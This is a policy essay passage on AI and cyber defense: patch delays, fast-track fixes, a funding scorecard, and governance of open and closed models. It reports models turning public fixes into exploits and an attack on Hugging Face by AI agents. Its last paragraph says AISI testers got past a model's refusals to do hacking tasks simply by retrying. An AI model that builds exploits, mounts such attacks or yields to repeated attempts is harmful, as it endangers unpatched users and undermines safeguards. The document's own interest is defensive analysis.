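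That delay has become more dangerous. Once a fix is public, an attacker can study it to find the flaw and then attack people who don't have the fix yet. This used to require scarce expertise, but Anthropic found that Mythos Preview could often turn a fix into a working attack by itself. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had done the same for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, using fixes that were public but had not yet reached users.

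A company could respond by setting a target that users receive every fix within, say, a day of its becoming public. It could check every month whether it was meeting that target and, once it was, spend any additional money on something else.

However, a stopping point can go out of date. Mozilla, the organization behind Firefox, explains in *The zero-days are numbered* that security teams had long accepted that they could not eliminate every attack, so they aimed to make attacks too expensive for anyone without a practically unlimited budget. This was a sensible stopping point, but it depended on the price of expertise. Epoch's $1,000 attacks suggest that any standard based on the attacker's costs needs regular review, although they used flaws that Mozilla had already fixed and so don't show that finding a hidden flaw is equally cheap. Mozilla has become more ambitious and now thinks defenders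 can "win, decisively".

Targets can also distort the work. Programmers under pressure to deliver fixes within a day may deliver bad ones. Some broad defenses, such as a system for detecting unfamiliar diseases, may go years without a real test, so their managers have to rely on exercises. These are reasons to choose measures carefully and use more than one, but they don't justify an open-ended program, because a government that funds one can't tell whether its spending is buying any protection.

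### A fast route for urgent needs

Commanders in Iraq waited 21 months for the first contracts for mine-resistant vehicles. A delay that long would be worse in AI defense, because open models catch up with closed ones on AISI's hacking tests in a fifth to a third of that time.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* describes an imbalance between attackers and defenders, in that a hospital can't change its tactics in a week the way a ransomware crew can. A fast-track procedure would let hospital staff install a fix before the usual approvals, or pay for outside help from an emergency fund. Mozilla moved people from other work to repair Firefox, and tells other organizations that they "may need to reprioritize everything else".

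Hugging Face needed help even faster in July, when it used GLM-5.2, an open model, to help defend itself during an attack by OpenAI's agents. An open model is useful in an emergency because the victim can run it without applying for access. Clem Delangue, who heads the company, argues that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. A critic quoted in the same article thinks this is overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders.

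Speed has its own risks. A hurried update can disable the equipment it was meant to protect, which patients may depend on. An organization that treats everything as urgent will also neglect slower work, including the broad defenses that take two years to build. The mine-resistant vehicles arrived quickly after 2007 partly because manufacturers already had working designs. A hospital can prepare in the same way by keeping a tested backup and a way to undo a bad update.

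Even so, this lesson has the best support of the four. The Iraq case shows in detail how a known need can go unmet. Nobody had to give the Marines an answer, and the same failure could easily happen in any large organization. Requiring someone to approve or refuse each urgent request by a set date takes almost no resources.

### Naming a danger to win support

Les Aspin and James Mattis both seem to have thought that the public more readily supports a defense plan that names an enemy. The argument for naming specific threats in AI defense is that voters and hospital boards can easily picture a hospital that can't open its patient records for a week, while few of them will get excited about "threat-agnostic resilience". They can also ask a year later whether the money has made such an outage less likely.

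The military evidence that naming enemies helps raise funding is weak, since defense spending rose greatly after 2001 even though official strategy had stopped naming them. There is better evidence that planners can end up planning mainly for their examples, as the Pentagon did with Iran in its work on the Persian Gulf.

Naming an attacker is also riskier than naming an event. In the Hugging Face breach, an American company's agents attacked a firm that used a Chinese model to help defend itself. A planner who had classified AI models as friendly or hostile by country would have misjudged both.

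People who want support for AI defense can avoid that mistake by describing the event without specifying the attacker. The example of the hospital without its records is specific enough for a budget request, and planners can then test their defenses against a gang, a government and a runaway agent. If the public insists on a culprit, this approach will be less persuasive than naming China or a terrorist group, but nobody has shown how much less.

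### A small scorecard

These lessons leave open how to divide money between a defense tailored to one known threat and a broad one. A simplified version of Davis's scorecard can help with that decision. The numbers below are invented. Costs are in billions of dollars, and existing protection has a score of 5.

| Option | Threats already seen | Threats not yet seen | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing protection | 5 | 5 | 0 |
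| Tailored defense | 8 | 5 | 0.1 |
| Broad defense | 7 | 7 | 0.5 |

Suppose a planner gives threats already seen a weight *w*, from 0 to 1, and gives the remaining weight to threats not yet seen. The tailored defense adds 3 points against seen threats and nothing against unseen ones, so its gain is 3*w*. The broad defense adds 2 points against both, so its gain is 2 whatever the weight.

Per billion dollars, the tailored defense gains 30*w* and the broad one gains 4, so the tailored defense is better value whenever *w* is above about 0.13. But it provides more total protection only when 3*w* is greater than 2, which means *w* must be above about 0.67.

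For any weight between those two numbers, the two comparisons favor different defenses. If a planner cares equally about both kinds of threat, the tailored defense gains 1.5 points at 15 points per billion dollars, and the broad defense gains 2 points at 4 points per billion. The better rate means only that the planner should buy the tailored defense first, not keep buying it, because a second copy of the same list of dangerous DNA sequences adds no protection.

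The budget determines whether the disagreement matters. With less than $0.5 billion, the planner can afford only the tailored defense. With $0.5 billion, the planner has to choose, and a weight below 0.67 favors the broad one. With $0.6 billion, the planner can buy both the tailored defense, for $0.1 billion, and the broad one, for $0.5 billion. Even if the two overlap so much that together they score only 8 and 7, the gain with equal weights is 2.5 points, more than either provides alone. A planner with $0.5 billion may therefore do better to look for another $0.1 billion than to argue about the weight.

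The right weight to give known threats depends partly on how long the defense takes to build and how long it will stay in use. A software fix that is ready next week will mostly face threats that people have already seen. A ventilation system that takes two years to install and lasts for twenty will face many that they haven't. The same planner could reasonably give known threats a high weight for the fix and a low one for the ventilation.

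The least reliable number in the table is the broad defense's score of 7 against threats nobody has seen. If the true score is 5.5, the broad defense's gain falls to 0.5 + 1.5*w*, and the tailored defense provides more total protection at any weight above 0.33. The Pentagon's early program for broad-spectrum drugs gives reason to doubt such scores, since the three drugs that reached human trials each worked against only one pathogen.

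### Who decides, who owns and who makes the threat

Davis wrote for the Secretary of Defense, who can choose one weight and order the military services to follow it. Secretaries often failed to make the services comply, but AI defense has no official with that authority. The Next Web reports that the White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking risk of certain closed models, and that it doesn't cover open models so far. The Department of Defense described a smaller version of this problem in 2001, when it wrote that responsibility for homeland security was spread over many federal, state and local organizations. AI defense also involves private companies and foreign governments.

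Private companies own the leading models and much of what an attacker would damage, which can be an advantage. Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) describes how quickly AI changed the search for flaws in Firefox. Mozilla credits better models and better techniques for directing them and filtering out false reports. It owned the software and employed the people who could repair it, so it didn't need a military service to sponsor a request for repairs. Most hospitals have no such team and have to wait for their suppliers to fix flaws.

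Private owners also have less reason to buy broad defenses. If one company pays to find and repair a flaw in software that thousands of others use, all of them benefit. If a hospital had to pay the whole cost of the broad defense in the scorecard but received only a quarter of the benefit, its gain would drop from 2 points to 0.5, and the tailored defense would protect it better at any weight above 0.17. The hospital could sensibly choose the tailored defense, but the country would end up with too little broad protection. The Pentagon had a similar problem with transport aircraft, but the Secretary of Defense could at least push the services to fund them.

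The largest difference is that AI developers can change the threat at its source. In its 2001 review, the Pentagon hoped that American strength would dissuade other countries from starting to compete in some kinds of weapons, and it could expect little more influence than that over an enemy's designs. Z.ai, by contrast, decided in August 2026 to hold back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the model's safeguards, and gave access only to selected security partners during that time. It had also trained the model to find security flaws, so a single company influenced both how dangerous the model was and when the public could get it.

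A two-week delay is short compared with a lag of four to seven months, but it may be long enough to install existing fixes, and defenders give up nothing for it. Governments could ask for longer delays, or for early access for hospitals and power companies, which no country could have asked of the Soviet Union. But each developer controls only its own models, and a competitor can make the delay pointless by releasing a similar model sooner.

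For an open model, this control also ends on the day of release. A developer can withdraw a closed model, monitor its use and ban dangerous customers. AISI points out that the developer of an open model permanently loses these options, because people keep their own copies. The remaining safeguards may not be much of an obstacle. When DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a hacking task, AISI's testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.
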